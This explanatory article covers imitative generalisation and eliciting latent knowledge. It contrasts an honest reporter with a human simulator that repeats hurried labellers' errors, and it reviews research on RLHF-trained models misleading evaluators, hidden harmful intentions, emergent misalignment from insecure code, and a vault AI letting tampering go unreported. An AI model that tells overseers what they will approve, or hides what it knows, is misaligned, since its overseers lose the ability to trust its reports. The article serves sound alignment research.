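# Imitative generalisation and the incentives encoded in human training data

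## What it means to train a model on human answers

Imitative generalisation is a proposed way of training artificial intelligence systems to answer questions that people cannot reliably answer by themselves. Beth Barnes described it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), based on work with Paul Christiano at OpenAI. It addresses a weakness in the common practice of training models on human answers. Those answers depend on the world, but also on what the people giving them know, how much time they have and what they stand to gain. A model that learns to reproduce the answers may also learn to reproduce their mistakes, and may keep doing so on questions where it has the information to do better.

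### Learning by prediction

Most large language models are first trained to predict text. The network receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the word the writer used becomes more probable. No step checks whether the passage is true. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of asking a model what happens if you break a mirror. A weak early model answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The second answer is false, but it better predicts how sentences about broken mirrors tend to end.

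A labeller is a person whose answers or judgements serve as training data. A standard training objective is to minimise the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the labeller's answer y to question x. This penalty is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. If nine in ten labellers would answer "yes" to a question, the model minimises its expected penalty by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9, whatever the right answer is. The model therefore learns to match the labelling process, meaning everything that produces the answers, including the labellers and their knowledge, time, tools, pay and motives.

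### The three-minute reader

Suppose a company wants a model that checks whether a document's summary is accurate. It pays people a fixed sum for each summary they mark "accurate" or "inaccurate". They have three minutes per item, which is enough to read the summary and about one page of the document. The labellers catch errors about the first page and miss errors about later ones.

Both conditions have counterparts in real work, though the reports concern different employers. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that people who rated answers for Google's chatbot had deadlines as short as three minutes. They had no specific expertise in the subjects they covered, which ranged from medication doses to state laws, and under their guidelines a "rigorous fact check" was unnecessary when they judged helpfulness. These contractors were paid by the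 hour. Google replied that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) investigates the platform Mindrift, which pays its "AI tutors" for each accurately completed task.

The questions "is the summary accurate?" and "what would a labeller mark after three minutes of reading?" have the same answer for a one-page memo, but can have different answers for a twelve-page report. For example, a summary might give the cost of a bridge as 40 million when a table on page nine lists it as 60 million. A labeller who doesn't reach that table in three minutes would mark the summary "accurate" even though it is wrong.

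Let D be the set of questions with human answers, and D' the set of questions we want answered, which may differ in kind. Here D contains one-page memos with their marks, and D' contains twelve-page reports. Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every item comes from the same pool and the choice of one item doesn't affect the choice of another. D and D' would have had this property if the company had put all its documents into one pool, picked several thousand at random for labelling and left the rest to the model. A model that agreed with the labellers on fresh items from D would then have agreed with them about as often on D'. But this agreement would not have made the marks accurate, because the labellers would have marked long reports in three minutes too, and the model would have reproduced those marks, including their failures to catch errors.

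So the company has a good reason to keep long reports out of D, because the marks on short memos are right. But leaving them out creates a distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a model is trained on and the cases it is later used on. Since D contains no long reports, nothing in it directly penalises any particular way of treating them.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

When data leave open which hypothesis is right, probability theory can still compare the hypotheses. The prior is how plausible a hypothesis is before one looks at the data. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. The posterior is how plausible the hypothesis is after one has seen the data. It is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, rescaled so that the results for all hypotheses sum to 1.

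Suppose labellers marked twenty short summaries and found six inaccurate. Suppose also that a sensible rule, "a summary is accurate if it agrees with the document", predicts all twenty marks. A lazy rule, "every summary is accurate", predicts only fourteen. To allow for labelling mistakes, let each rule assign a probability of 0.95 to the mark it predicts and 0.05 to the other. Both rules assign the same probability to the fourteen "accurate" marks. For each of the other six, the sensible rule assigns nineteen times the probability that the lazy rule does, so its overall likelihood is 19⁶, or about 47 million, times that of the lazy rule. Someone who initially thought the lazy rule a thousand times more plausible than the sensible one should now think the sensible rule about 47,000 times more plausible.

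If the lazy rule is instead "a summary is accurate if a reader with three minutes would mark it accurate", it predicts the same twenty marks on short memos as the sensible rule. The likelihoods are then equal, so the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors, and twenty thousand more short memos would not change it.

A neural network's architecture, initial weights and optimisation procedure make some rules easier to learn than others. This tendency acts as its prior, although nobody wrote it down. It may differ from the human prior, which is how plausible people find a hypothesis before they see how well it fits the data. Barnes gives the example of a network that may identify huskies by the snow around them. This rule fits the training photographs perfectly, but no person would find it plausible.

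### The honest reporter and the human simulator

An honest reporter is a model that answers with what it takes to be true. If it has registered the figure on page nine of the bridge report, it marks the summary "inaccurate". A human simulator is a model that answers with what the labeller would say. It marks the same summary "accurate", because a reader who stops after the first page would. The two models have identical records on D.

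The literature has several names for the pair. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, calls the honest reporter the "direct translator" because it translates the model's own picture of a situation into human terms. It gives the answer the person should believe, while the "human simulator", also the report's term, gives the answer the person would believe after seeing the same evidence. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021) calls the two the "intended policy" and the "instrumental policy". The human simulator is also called the "evaluation simulator".

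Christiano's "instrumental policy" is slightly broader than the human simulator, because it covers any way of scoring well in training that uses true answers only as a means to the score. In a companion piece, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021), he describes the "instrumental model" as one that predicts the output of the whole process that produced the training data. So if the company gives its labellers a search tool, a human simulator will learn to predict labellers who have one, and will make fewer mistakes while remaining a human simulator.

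Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* helps distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator by comparing two situations that look identical to the person but differ in fact. Only the human simulator must give the same answer in both. In the bridge case, the two situations would be two reports with the same summary and first page, but with 40 million in the table on page nine of one and 60 million in the other.

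At least in simple cases, what a model "takes to be true" can be understood through the information it uses. Christiano's standard is that if a model relies on a piece of information to do some task well, it should rely on the same information when it answers questions. For example, if a system buys a stock because it predicts a merger, an honest version would tell its owner about the merger. By the same standard, a network that uses the 60 million on page nine to work out a missing total on page eleven has the figure available, and an honest reporter built on that network would use it to judge the summary.

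Honesty in this sense does not guarantee a correct answer. Researchers at Anthropic, drawing on a benchmark called MASK, separate honesty (saying what you believe) from accuracy (believing what is true). An honest reporter that misread the table would mark the summary wrongly but still be honest. Ordinary training also may not give a model beliefs to report. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, warn that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. If that is true of a model, the question of whether it reports its own beliefs or its labellers' has no clear answer. Most of the argument over the two rules assumes that the model has the information and is about whether its answers will use it.

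### Facts, limits and motives

The label "accurate" on the bridge report is some evidence about the facts, since the summary probably does agree with page one. It is also evidence about the labeller's limits, because only someone short of time or knowledge would have approved the wrong figure in good faith. The labeller's motives may also have influenced it, since a person paid a fixed sum per item loses money by reading to page nine.

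Labellers are limited by more than time. Irving and Askell list biases that distort quick judgements, missing knowledge of the subject, and problems that need more computation than a person can do in the time available. They give the example of judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice, which may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Labellers are also limited by their tools. One with a search function that covers the whole report could find the table in seconds.

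Labellers' motives include pay, reputation, and the approval of whoever reviews their work. These motives can make an answer less accurate even when the labeller knows the facts. If a company pays only for marked errors that a reviewer confirms, and the reviewer stops after the first page, a labeller who finds an error on page nine has a reason not to report it. The contractors in Alba's report believed that automated systems graded them in ways they could not see, and one said that a system flagged people for taking too long, which Google disputed.

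A labeller's limits and motives can produce the same marks but need different remedies. An extra hour per report would fix a shortage of time, but it would do little for someone on piece rates, who could spend the hour on twenty more items. On new material, a human simulator that has learned only the time limit will pass late errors of every sort, while one that has learned to seek the reviewer's approval will change its answers depending on the reviewer. The company's records contain only the marks, not the labeller's reading time or reasons. Such a motive is a latent variable, a quantity that affects the data but that nobody observes, though a model may be able to infer it from patterns in the answers.

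### Questions that people cannot check

For twelve-page reports, the company can pay an expert to read a few hundred in full, then add the expert's marks to D. A model that simulates the three-minute reader would then do badly on D. Christiano (2021), in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, orders questions by how much such measures can help. People can answer some questions quickly and others only with careful thought. On harder questions, careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch. The hardest questions are ones that people never get right.

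Better procedures enlarge D. Barnes points out that training can also use questions that people can't answer themselves but can settle by experiment or by recognising a good answer when they see one. She still thinks this is unlikely to cover everything a model might learn from its data. Nobody can supply correct labels for the remaining questions, either for training or for testing. Christiano and colleagues picture a vault whose camera shows a diamond in its place after a thief has tampered with the camera. The people who train the system see a safe diamond, so a human simulator will report that it is safe. An honest reporter would be most useful on questions like this, because its owners have no other source for the answer.

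A gap between what people approve and what is correct already appears on much easier material. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The study gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems, then compared their verdicts with known correct ones. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but the rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the text questions and by 18.3% on the programs. The experiment shows that training for approval can make errors harder for hurried people to catch, but it is not direct evidence of a human simulator, because it does not settle whether the models had the right answers available and withheld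 them.

Researchers draw different conclusions from this. Some expect a model to end up predicting its labellers, because that rule fits their mistakes as well as their correct answers. Others expect a sufficiently capable model to answer honestly, because reporting what it already represents is a natural thing to learn. Christiano had the impression in 2021 that a large fraction of the optimists among machine-learning researchers hoped for something like this. Proponents of imitative generalisation would rather not rely on either prediction, and want people to use a hypothesis they can read to decide how the lessons of D extend to D'. Still others think developers should tell the model how its labels were produced, so that it can attribute the missed error on page nine to the three minutes and the piece rate.

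## How a model infers the motives and resources of the people behind its data

A model has to learn something about a hurried labeller to predict the labeller's judgements or correct for their haste. It can learn this from the text or marks that people produce, because people with different knowledge and aims write and judge differently.

### Text as evidence about its author

If a product review begins, "I really wanted to love these boots," the writer is probably disappointed, and a model that infers this will give more probability to the complaint that follows. Information about the author lowers the prediction penalty whenever authors differ and each is fairly consistent.

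In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) develops this argument with the belief-desire-intention model, a general description of goal-directed behaviour. An author has beliefs B about the state of the world and desires D about how it should be. Together these produce an intention I to communicate something, which leads to an utterance U. The training data contain only the utterances. A language model approximates p(U), the probability of each text summed over all the authors who might have written it.

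Let *a* stand for a kind of author with particular beliefs and desires. By the rules of probability, the best prediction of the next word is a weighted average:

p(next word | text so far) = Σₐ p(a | text so far) × p(next word | text so far, a)

The weight p(a | text so far) is a posterior over authors. A network that predicts well must approximate the average of authors' predictions under these weights, and one way to do so is to keep track of the likely author.

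Andreas tested the argument on an invented encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions by a single author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict 10,000 such articles, then had it generate new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with a type B author, and the remaining 36% only with a type O author. A simple classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set that state to its average over type A articles, the network produced type A propositions 89% of the time.

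Real text can give a similar result. Andreas describes work by Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 internal units came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and its value predicted with 92% accuracy whether the rating was high or low. Fixing the unit at one extreme or the other controlled whether the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

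Models can also represent how much a person knows. Andreas gave a 2022 version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model continued with the correct prediction that both would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, then added that this is incorrect and explained why. The model had both the fact and the uninformed person's likely belief available. This ability is necessary for a model to be a human simulator, but not sufficient.

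Andreas claims only that language models *sometimes* form partial and approximate representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write next. The models of the time also produced text that no coherent author would write. One model was given a sentence whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and it added that the mother always used to make it for them.

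### Inferring that a labeller was in a hurry

The same kind of inference works on marks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose some long reports get into the company's labelled data after all, and the model sees several marks by the same person. An error is "late" if only the later pages of a report reveal it. The probability of passing a summary that contains a late error is 0.05 for a careful labeller and 0.90 for a hurried one. Before any marks come in, the person is equally likely to be either kind of labeller.

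Suppose the labeller passes one late error. The odds that the labeller is hurried become 0.90 to 0.05, or 18 to 1, which is a probability of 18/19, or about 0.947. The probability that the same person passes the next late error is then

(18/19 × 0.90) + (1/19 × 0.05) ≈ 0.855

A careful labeller catches a late error with probability 0.95, and a hurried one with probability 0.10. Each further late error that the labeller passes therefore multiplies the odds that they are hurried by 18, while each one they catch divides those odds by 9.5.

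| Marks so far on summaries with late errors | Odds, hurried to careful | Chance of passing the next late error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.475 |
| One passed | 18 to 1 | 0.855 |
| Three passed | 5,832 to 1 | 0.900 |
| Three passed, one caught | about 614 to 1 | 0.899 |

Training rewards a model for making this update. A predictor that ignored the labeller's record would give each pass a probability of 0.475, and its total penalty over three passes would be 2.23, using natural logarithms. One that updated after each mark would have a total penalty of 1.01. The network does not need to carry out the calculation explicitly, as long as its predictions resemble the result.

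The calculation works only if the model can detect the late error in the summary. If it can't, the "accurate" mark appears correct and reveals little about the person who gave it. As a model gets better at checking summaries, it also gets more evidence about its labellers' limits.

One-page memos would leave both kinds of labeller equally likely. A model that had seen no other marks might still expect one kind to be more common, because its earlier training text may describe how companies run labelling work.

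A human simulator that learns a labeller is hurried uses this to predict the labeller's next mark, while an honest reporter could use it to give the mark less weight as evidence about the summary. Ordinary training scores only the predicted mark, and there is a proof that learnable errors, meaning mistakes in a pattern a model can predict, favour the human simulator.

### Telling a motive from a limit

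A model can infer a motive the same way it infers a shortage of time, if the motive affects the marks. Suppose the company pays only for confirmed errors and has two reviewers, one who is thorough and one who stops after the first page. A labeller who wants the reviewer's approval reads every report in full but marks only the errors that the reviewer will confirm. This labeller leaves a late error unmarked with probability 0.90 under the first-page reviewer and 0.10 under the thorough one. A hurried labeller leaves it unmarked with probability 0.90 under either reviewer.

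An approval-seeking labeller and a hurried one are equally likely to pass a late error under the first-page reviewer, so that mark alone cannot separate them. Suppose the same person then catches a late error under the thorough reviewer. The pair of marks has a probability of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 if the labeller seeks approval, and 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 if the labeller is hurried. The marks are therefore nine times as probable from an approval-seeking labeller as from a hurried one. They are about seventeen times as probable as from a careful labeller, who would probably have caught both errors.

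A change in pay can also distinguish between the explanations. If the company switches from piece rates to an hourly wage but keeps its software's three-minute limit, someone who was skimming to earn more may start using the full three minutes, while someone who already used them will still miss the table on page nine.

If every labeller has the same reviewer, pay and deadline, approval-seeking and haste may explain each mark equally well. Which explanation a model favours then depends entirely on its prior. To tell the two explanations apart, the company would have to vary the labellers' incentives or time limits, or collect other evidence, such as a record of which pages they opened.

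Andreas draws a related distinction between beliefs and desires. An agent's belief is an internal state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. Its desire is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does. This suggests a test for labellers. If their marks change when they are shown more of the document, they lacked information, and if their marks change when the reward changes, they had a motive. Andreas notes that beliefs and desires may be hard to separate in an agent made of one large neural network.

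People routinely draw conclusions about incentives. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how language models handle attempts to persuade them, cites earlier research in which people found a scientific result less credible when they learned that it was privately funded. A language model can learn from text that contains such judgements, although this does not show how well it would make them about its own labellers.

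### Hidden intentions in ordinary-looking answers

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested whether a model's probabilities contain information about an intention that readers cannot see. The study used Olmo 3, a small open model with seven billion parameters. In one condition, the model had a hidden instruction that it secretly wanted to harm the user, but had no opportunity to do so in this situation and should act "helpful, harmless, and honest". In the other, it had no such instruction. Both versions answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives you too much change. Amram then removed answers that contained revealing words or that another model judged harmful or unusual.

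A base model, meaning one that has had only the initial training to predict text, scored each remaining answer twice. The first time, the answer followed a header describing an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user. The second time, it followed a neutral header. The score was

log p(answer | harmful header) − log p(answer | neutral header)

Amram added the scores of 30 answers. The scores are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying odds, as in the calculation about the hurried labeller.

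The study reports its results as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen set of 30 answers from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen set from the other. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the scores tend to point the wrong way. The base model separated the secretly harmful version from the neutral one with an AUC of 0.94. When Amram showed GPT-4.1 the two possible instructions and asked which one had produced each answer, the AUC was 0.48. The model that had written the answers did worse on this question, at 0.36.

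The base model could also distinguish a secret desire to harm from a secret desire to become the user's closest friend, with an AUC of 0.88, so it was probably not detecting only the presence of a secret. But it could not tell the two versions apart when they wrote sequences of numbers instead of advice (AUC 0.52). Qwen, a base model from a different family, still reached 0.82 in distinguishing Olmo's harmful answers from its neutral ones, so the signal does not depend entirely on quirks shared within one model family.

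The generators in this experiment were prompted models rather than people, and Amram supplied headers that closely matched their instructions. A vaguer header, mentioning only "a hidden intention", separated the harmful version from the neutral one just as well. It also separated answers by a version that was told to love owls and had no secret. Amram concludes that the vague header mostly detected the presence of some instruction. When Amram read the scores as odds, they also overstated the strength of the evidence. The figure of 5,832 to 1 in the labeller example needs the same caution, because it assumes that the probabilities are right and that the marks are independent for a given kind of labeller.

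With the real instructions provided, the generating model's probabilities separated the two groups better than the base model's did. Yet the generating model did worse than chance when asked directly which instruction had produced an answer. A model can therefore hold information about the source of a text without using it in a direct reply, which matters for honesty.

Amram's experiment grew out of research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues instructed one model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, came to prefer owls after training on those numbers. They found that the effect was weak or absent when the two models came from different base models. Amram did not reproduce this transfer. Students trained on the owl-loving model's numbers named owls as their favourite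 animal at most 2% of the time. But students trained on the secretly harmful model's answers still wrote text in which the base model could detect the signal, even though they behaved no more harmfully than other students.

### Recognising a particular writer

Sometimes a model can go further and name the author. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or the names of the 3,342 reviewers, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

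The same model named the reviewer for 78% of recent public reviews from the Nature family of journals, excluding those that a detector flagged as AI-written. For recent Reddit comments, it gave the correct username 31% of the time. This rose to 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and fell to 2% for people who had not posted there.

Some clues to a writer's identity are obvious, such as self-citation. Among 1,559 public reviews from a range of journals, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. Subject matter explains only part of a model's ability to identify writers. On 34 recent papers about language processing, a related model, Claude Opus 5.5, could name an author of 12% of the papers from keywords alone, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. When Desai and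 colleagues had another model rewrite a set of private reviews to disguise their style, the accuracy of two of the models they tested fell from about 41% to about 15%.

These successes depend heavily on the model's familiarity with the author. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by conference reviewers whose names it rated as most familiar, but none by those whose names it rated as wholly unfamiliar. An annotation contractor who has published little would be very hard to name, and the word "accurate" provides far less material than a page of prose. But a human simulator can predict the contractor's labels without a name if it learns the habit of stopping after page one, either from a run of marks or from a pattern that many labellers share.

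### Flawed code and the purpose behind it

The experiments so far test what a model can infer from a text it is given. Training can also change a model's general behaviour, and the change seems to depend on the intention the data imply. The main evidence comes from fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers an ordinary programming request with insecure code and gives no warning. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the models praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

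How often it happens depends on the model and the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives rates of roughly 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1, and notes a replication on an open Qwen model.

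As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for teaching purposes, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) likewise reports that neither the teaching version nor secure code produced the effect.

The code was the same in both cases, so learning to write insecure code cannot by itself explain the misalignment. The requests changed what the code implied about its writer. Someone who hides a flaw in a program from the user may well be malicious, whereas someone who gives a teacher a flawed example on request is being helpful. In the labeller calculation's terms, unrequested insecure code is much more probable from a malicious writer than from a helpful one, while requested insecure code is about equally probable from both.

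A programmer who knew nothing about security could have written the same code without ill will. If training had taught the model only that the assistant is ignorant about security, one would expect it to write worse programs, but not to praise Nazis. So if the model did draw an inference about the writer, it attributed the code at least partly to a bad motive.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this explanation into a general account of AI assistants. A persona is a character that a language model can simulate, such as a real person, a fictional villain or a robot from a film. The model learns many personas during its initial training on text. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and each dialogue is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

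*The Persona Selection Model* describes the result as a posterior distribution over personas. If the training examples consist of inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, one can write the idea as

p(persona | examples) ∝ p(persona) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, persona)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and Π means that one multiplies the terms for all the examples. An example gives more weight to personas that would probably have produced its output, and less to the others. For unrequested insecure code, the post lists three candidates that gain weight: someone malicious, someone trying to sabotage users, and someone who is generally sarcastic.

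The account also applies to a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds and went on to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming that the United States had 38 states. People who use those names are more likely to have lived then. The account explains inoculation prompting, a training technique that explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour, in the same way as it explains the teaching control.

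Marks and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a feature inside GPT-4o that was more active after emergent misalignment. Strengthening or weakening it made the misbehaviour more or less common. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the fine-tuning drew on something the model had already learned. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find such reused features more easily than ones that form during later training, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

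Amram presents the hidden-intention experiment as support for this account, because the account predicts that a base model already represents the traits of later assistants. The experiment supports that prediction, but it provides much less evidence that training selects among personas as the formula describes, since the generators got their intentions from an instruction rather than from training.

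### Doubts about inferred intent

Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1, after training on the teaching version used as a control, was significantly misaligned when the test questions included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The original tests did not detect this because they contained no such cues.

Other data produced the same kind of conditional behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of harmless recipes and poisoned fish recipes, with the fish recipes making up 20% of the total. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip. This fits the idea that a model learns about the author of its data, in this case an author who behaves badly in particular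 circumstances. A stated teaching purpose may therefore confine the bad behaviour without removing it.

The control also failed to replicate in a smaller model. Nadaf calculated the first update that training on each version of the data would make to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For 69% of 75 clusters of test prompts, the ordinary insecure-code data pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the teaching data did. This suggests that the stated purpose affects learning from the start, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two versions shared. The original pattern was absent after training, when 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned with the insecure-code data and 4.5 to 8.0% with the teaching data.

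Nadaf contrasts two explanations of emergent misalignment. On the inference account, the model treats bad examples as evidence about who produced them, and its revised picture of that author affects its answers on every subject. On the accumulation account, training strengthens whatever internal directions help with the narrow task, and some of these happen to affect other behaviour.

To test these accounts, Nadaf had the model process the same answers twice before any harmful fine-tuning, first with the speaker described as reckless and then as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions that represent the kind of speaker. Blocking these directions during harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. This favours the inference account, because the relevant structure existed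 before the harmful training began. However, blocking the speaker directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show that one can prevent that behaviour from spreading while still letting the model learn it.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. They reject the idea that the model takes on a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Models simply instructed to be evil did not show this pattern consistently.

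Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer functions that return the same advice. Such changes cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. Intent alone does not easily explain this drop, because someone who puts harmful advice into a function seems no better-intentioned than someone who gives it in a sentence. However, the distance between the training data and the test questions has not yet explained the teaching control. It could if adding a teaching purpose to the requests made that distance large enough.

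Another possibility is that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by adding a training objective that preserves how the model answers questionnaires as different personas. If the Assistant still became harmful while the other personas stayed distinct, that would mean the Assistant's character can shift without such damage.

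The persona selection model is compatible with some of this evidence, because it allows the Assistant to vary with context and is not meant to explain everything an AI system does. But this flexibility also makes it harder to refute. A stricter test would require researchers to state in advance which persona a dataset favours and in which contexts that persona's behaviour should appear.

None of these experiments trained a model on marks from paid labellers. If the persona account is right, each "accurate" mark on a faulty summary is evidence about the kind of Assistant that would give it. The marks could fit an Assistant that had three minutes to read or one that does not care whether summaries are accurate, but the second would be unreliable on far more than long reports.

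## The case that a model will learn to predict its labellers

A model that infers its labellers were in a hurry can use this to predict their labels. Paul Christiano has argued since 2020 that ordinary training may favour such a model even when it has the information to answer correctly. One reason is simplicity, since a model that can already predict people may need little extra machinery to give their answers, whereas reporting its own information requires translating it into language. Another is that a model that simulates its labellers reproduces their learnable errors, so it fits flawed labels better than a model that reports honestly.

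### Information that nobody can check

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) describes a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Its developers can compare each prediction with what she actually says. The model may predict her well because it represents her thoughts in detail, but nobody can check a description of those thoughts in the same way. Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on checkable questions would also report it correctly, and he calls all other information inaccessible.

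Suppose the developers want to know whether Alice is happy with an agreement. They could reward the model for correct answers to checkable questions and for plausible, consistent answers to the rest. The model could earn this reward by putting its representation of Alice into words, but it could also earn it by predicting which answer the developers would rate most highly. The developers can always check which answers they rate highly, so a model that is good at checkable questions can make this prediction too.

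The swap works better as models improve. A weak model predicts ratings poorly and might lose reward by relying on its predictions. Christiano expects the swap to score at least as well as the honest translation once a model predicts human judgement about as well as people do. Adding more checks doesn't obviously help, because a model that can predict the result of a check can choose an answer that passes it.

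He also thinks people who can't get at inaccessible information will lose out to AI systems that use it. He compares such people to a company that runs itself entirely on easily tested metrics. Its code would become unmaintainable and it would use up its customers' goodwill, because the tests measure neither maintainability nor goodwill.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues' 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge illustrates the problem with an AI system that runs the equipment of a vault holding a diamond. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve. Some of these actions protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and leave the camera pointing at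 a picture of it. Both kinds produce the same footage, so the search does not favour the actions that protect the diamond. But to predict that the camera will show a picture of the diamond, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere.

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report information like this. The obvious method is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in words. Developers would train the reporter on scenes that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers only in obvious ways. An honest reporter and a human simulator would both answer every question about these scenes correctly.

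Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, would find, and they don't claim it would probably be the simulator. Their method is a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training and a "breaker" describes a plausible case where it fails. Even an unlikely failure defeats a proposal if it is coherent. They set this standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another.

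The builder can try to improve the labels by having a person tamper with the vault on purpose and then label the footage, knowing what an ordinary viewer would miss. This catches a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. The builder could then give people AI assistants that do scientific research, but the reporter could simulate people with those assistants. Such a reporter would still miss an attack that exploits a property of transistors that neither the people nor the assistants have discovered.

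Christiano and colleagues think the predictor might have learnt about that property anyway, because learning to predict something can take much less computation than learning to explain it. A network might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the computation needed by one that could also explain why. Imitative generalisation is meant to close this gap, but they argue that it has problems if the best predictor uses concepts that people don't share.

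### The simplicity argument

One can measure a rule's complexity by the number of bits needed to describe it. Under a simplicity prior, a rule that takes *k* bits has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves the probability.

In 2021 Christiano illustrated the argument with invented figures. Suppose a model's picture of the world takes a trillion bits to describe. Given that picture, a human simulator takes another 1,000 bits and an honest reporter another 10,000. The trillion bits are common to both and cancel out, so the prior favours the simulator by 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ to 1.

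The simulator is simple in this example because a detailed picture of the world already includes the labellers and the process that records their answers. The simulator only has to find the part that predicts the recorded answer and copy its prediction. The honest reporter needs rules that connect the model's internal quantities to words. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the reporter needs a rule for which points count as "inside the vault". It would need other rules for "stolen", "accurate" and every other word people use in their questions.

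Whether the gap is real depends on how much of this work the model has already done. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), which came out of work with Christiano, Hubinger points out that a model can't predict what people say without learning a great deal about language. An honest reporter might reuse that knowledge. We would then count only the length of the translation *given* the picture of the world, which could be far below 10,000 bits. Hubinger thought it very plausible that this would remove the simulator's advantage.

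He also described two cases in which it wouldn't. The model might represent people at the level of individual neurons, with no convenient place to read off what a word means. Or it might contain a usable account of how people connect words to facts, but with their biases included, because the model needs those to predict people. The simplest way for a reporter to reuse that account would be to copy it whole, and it would then repeat people's mistakes.

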